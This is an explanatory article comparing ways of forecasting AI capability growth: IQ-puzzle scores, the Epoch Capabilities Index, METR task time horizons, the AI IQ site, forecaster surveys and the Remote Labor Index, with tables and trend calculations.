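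Jaš's offline projection did better. It put the score at 140 in June 2026, and the actual record was 136 in July. His offline series also starts too low, at about 70 compared with Diakov's 92. A line from 92 in March 2024 to GPT-5.6's 136 rises about 19 points a year, and all the records in between lie within 5 points of it. The slowdown in the winter before GPT-5.6 is hard to see because it amounts to only a few points, about the size of the error in the scores. If the offline record stayed on this line, it reached 140 around October 2026.

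## How does an IQ trend compare with other ways of forecasting AI progress?

In 2026, the best models began to solve nearly every puzzle on Lott's public test, so it could no longer measure much further improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, on a single scale. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the scale has no fixed maximum.

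### One scale from many tests

The index gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the scores models actually got, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and a much stronger model should score close to 100. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests together. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. It also runs some tests itself, because developers may publish only their best results. The index can still overrate a model whose developer trained it to do well on particular benchmarks.

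ECI scores look like IQ scores but use a different scale, which is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale isn't based on a human norm sample, so GPT-5's 150 can't be used to estimate how many people it would beat.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Each rate is the slope of a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out, 13 for reasoning models and 10 for the others.

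The ECI trend also comes with a margin of error, which Lott's forecasts lacked. Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and allows for the scatter of models around it. The line gives a score of 170 for 1 January 2027, and a record-setting model released that day should have a 90% chance of scoring between 166 and 176. In the data up to 1 September 2026, the record was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about a point lower. If the record is still well below 166 at the new year, the trend has probably slowed.

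### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon.

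A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

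Time horizons grow exponentially, so METR reports how long they take to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record (3.6 times a year) and 130.8 days for models released since 2023 (6.9 times a year). *METR time horizons now 10x/year* starts the trend in 2024 and finds a tenfold rise per year, but forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The starting date affects these estimates as much as it did Lott's.

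In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If T is the doubling time, the wait until a model reaches 8 hours at the same success rate is

T × log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.37 × T

That is 179 days with the faster doubling time and 269 days with the slower one, so a model should reach 8 hours between early November 2026 and early February 2027. (METR's doubling times are for 50 percent success, but it says the two trends are very similar.)

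This forecast is more informative than "140 IQ" because it describes a software task that would take a skilled person a full working day. Forecasters can also build on it. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that used METR's horizons to estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

METR's measure has a ceiling too, though a less rigid one than Lott's. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how quickly models approached that limit. Its writer had extended METR's trend and forecast a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had already reached about 12 hours. The writer doesn't take that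 number literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks are often guesses rather than measurements.

### The same models on three scales

The next table compares Lott's public scores with the other two measures. The time horizons, which Epoch AI republished, come from METR's original set of tasks and use the 50 percent success rate.

| Model | Lott's public test | ECI | METR time horizon |
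|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 126.5 | 6 minutes |
| o1 (preview version) | 120 | 135.8 | 22 minutes |
| o3 | 136 | 147.1 | 91 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 118 | 143.0 | 86 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 155.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | 158.6 | – |

All three put the OpenAI models in the same order, which supports Lott's approach, since 35 puzzles were enough to follow the broad direction of progress. But they place two of the Claude models differently.

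Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 16 points on Lott's test and was practically level with it on the other tests. Lott had given each model his test only twice, so chance could explain a gap that size. Claude 3 may also have been unusually good at puzzles described in words. The rise to 101 that prompted Lott's first forecast therefore probably didn't reflect a big advance in general ability.

Claude 4 Opus shows the opposite problem, because its IQ score didn't reflect a large improvement in programming. It scored two points below o1, a model from eight months earlier, on Lott's test. Yet its time horizon on METR's measure was nearly four times as long as o1's, and the two models' margins of error don't overlap on that measure or on the ECI.

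### Did they all speed up with o1?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures, namely the ECI, METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of maths tests. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no change in the rate of improvement. It gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning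 code, without outside tools, and has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

Lott's public record has much the same shape. It rose about 11 points a year before o1, jumped with o1, and then rose about 22 points a year until December 2025. But a single straight line also fits it fairly well, and the slow early period depends on the doubtful gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3. His record is therefore weak evidence for a speed-up by itself.

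The timing of the change is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI trend to April 2024, five months before o1's release, and the change in METR's trend to October. Its 90 percent interval for the ECI change ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before o1's release. But the analysis required the lines before and after the change to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. A jump in September, when o1 was released, would make the steeper line seem to start earlier.

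Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and maths. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct ones. Lott's test adds evidence that the improvement went at least somewhat beyond those fields, because his puzzles involve neither and scores on them jumped too. The improvement may not extend to work without a single right answer, since each of his puzzles has one.

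### Other ways to give AI an IQ

The engineer and investor Ryan Shea launched AI IQ in May 2026, with scores for more than 50 models. As VentureBeat (2026) explains, the site groups 12 benchmarks under abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. It converts each benchmark result to an IQ and averages the four groups:

IQ = ¼ × (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

The site limits how much a score can rise from benchmarks that are easier or possibly contaminated, and it lowers a model's score for missing results. GPT-5.5 ranked first with about 136.

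Shea's site, AI IQ, covers much more than Lott's puzzles do, but its link to human IQ is weaker. Mensa Norway publishes a conversion from test scores to IQ that is meant for people, while AI IQ relies on "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", so someone has to decide what IQ a given benchmark result deserves. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 131 on Shea's site and 141 on Lott's public test, and neither score can be used to correct the other. Critics quoted by VentureBeat complained that the site hadn't fully explained how it made or checked the curves, and that models' abilities are too uneven to be summarized by one number. According to *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale*, the site calls IQ a metaphor.

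The trend also depends on the hand-drawn curves. The best models on AI IQ gained roughly 60 points in 30 months, or 24 a year, but different curves could have made that 15 or 35 a year. The wider range of tests doesn't remove the ceiling on scores either. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent and 95.8 percent on the two benchmarks that make up AI IQ's abstract score. Shea would need harder benchmarks to keep measuring progress in that category.

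Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used a simpler rule in 2025, saying that AI was gaining about one standard deviation of IQ, or 15 points, a year. This was a rough impression rather than a measurement. Lott's rates through 2025 were higher, at 22 points a year on the public test and 19 on the offline one. Over three years, Altman's rate gives a gain 21 points smaller than the public test's rate.

Another method uses no IQ questions and instead estimates how rare a person with the same ability would be. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies it to maths contests. About 7,000 American students a year qualify for a contest called the AIME, out of some 4.1 million people born in the same year. That is about 1 in 600, the rarity of an IQ of 144, and according to the post, o1 reached this level in 2024. The same model scored 120 on Lott's puzzles. The maths figure is probably too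 high, because many students who could qualify never enter, but much of the gap may be real, since a model can be exceptional at maths and only good at puzzles.

Despite these problems, the IQ scale has a big advantage in that most people roughly know what scores of 100 and 140 mean. An ECI of 159 means nothing to someone who doesn't know how GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed. IQ also compares a model directly with people, which the ECI can't do. METR's horizons compare models with people too, and hours are even more familiar than IQ points.

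### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can account for factors that a fitted line leaves out, such as a coming chip shortage or a new training method. They have predicted AI's performance on IQ tests for years. In *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20% of previously unseen IQ-test*, isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users in March 2020 whether AI would solve at least 20 percent of puzzles it had never seen. They put the chance at 99 percent, and the question resolved as yes that May.

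A harder question, Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve a 98th percentile score or higher* (2020), was about a Mensa admission test. By July 2025, its 105 forecasters had a median date of January 2026 and a middle 50 percent range of November 2024 to January 2028.

Metaculus' *When will the first AI model exceed 130 IQ for a test* (2025) is closest to Lott's forecast, because it concerns unseen tests. The question opened on 30 March 2025, and forecasters estimated April 2026, with a middle range of December 2025 to October 2026. If Lott's offline test counts, GPT-5.6 passed 130 in July 2026, within that range and about three months later than estimated. A straight line would have done about as well. Starting from o1's offline score of about 100 and adding 23 points a year, the rate at the time, gives January 2026, about six months too early.

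The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts over a much longer period in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a middle range of 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047. Together, the experts' 80 percent chance and 2050 median imply roughly a 40 percent chance of such a system by 2050.

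The same panel was too cautious about the near future. When the survey began, the best 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028, but METR's trend reaches 8 hours in late 2026 or early 2027. For the next year or so, the trend looks like the better guide. It can't answer a question about every office job in 2050, because METR tests only a few kinds of work.

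### From test scores to paid work

On Lott's puzzles, o1 passed the 90th percentile of the general population in September 2024. The experts' median date for AI to pass the 90th percentile of professionals at their own jobs is 26 years later. Even if the experts are much too cautious, they clearly think a puzzle test doesn't measure most of what makes a job difficult.

The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly, by giving AI models real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and count the projects on which the AI did at least as well. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5 percent to 16.1 percent of projects in eight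 months. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 percent.

GPT-5.5 scores about a point higher than Opus 4.8 on the ECI, but Opus 4.8 completed more freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 scores only 4 to 5 points higher than either model but completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. A steady rise in test scores can therefore bring a sudden rise in usable work, perhaps because a client can't use a project until every part of it is good enough.

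For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the writer tried to get the best AI agents to do three tasks that staff at Epoch AI had already done, with a strong preference for tasks from their own work. The writer considers this an underrated way to track AI's effect on jobs, because benchmarks all seem to be running into the same bottlenecks. Three tasks are too few to show a trend, and someone has to judge the results by hand. Lott's puzzles are far easier to score and repeat, but unlike most jobs, each puzzle supplies the problem and six possible answers, one of which is guaranteed to be right.
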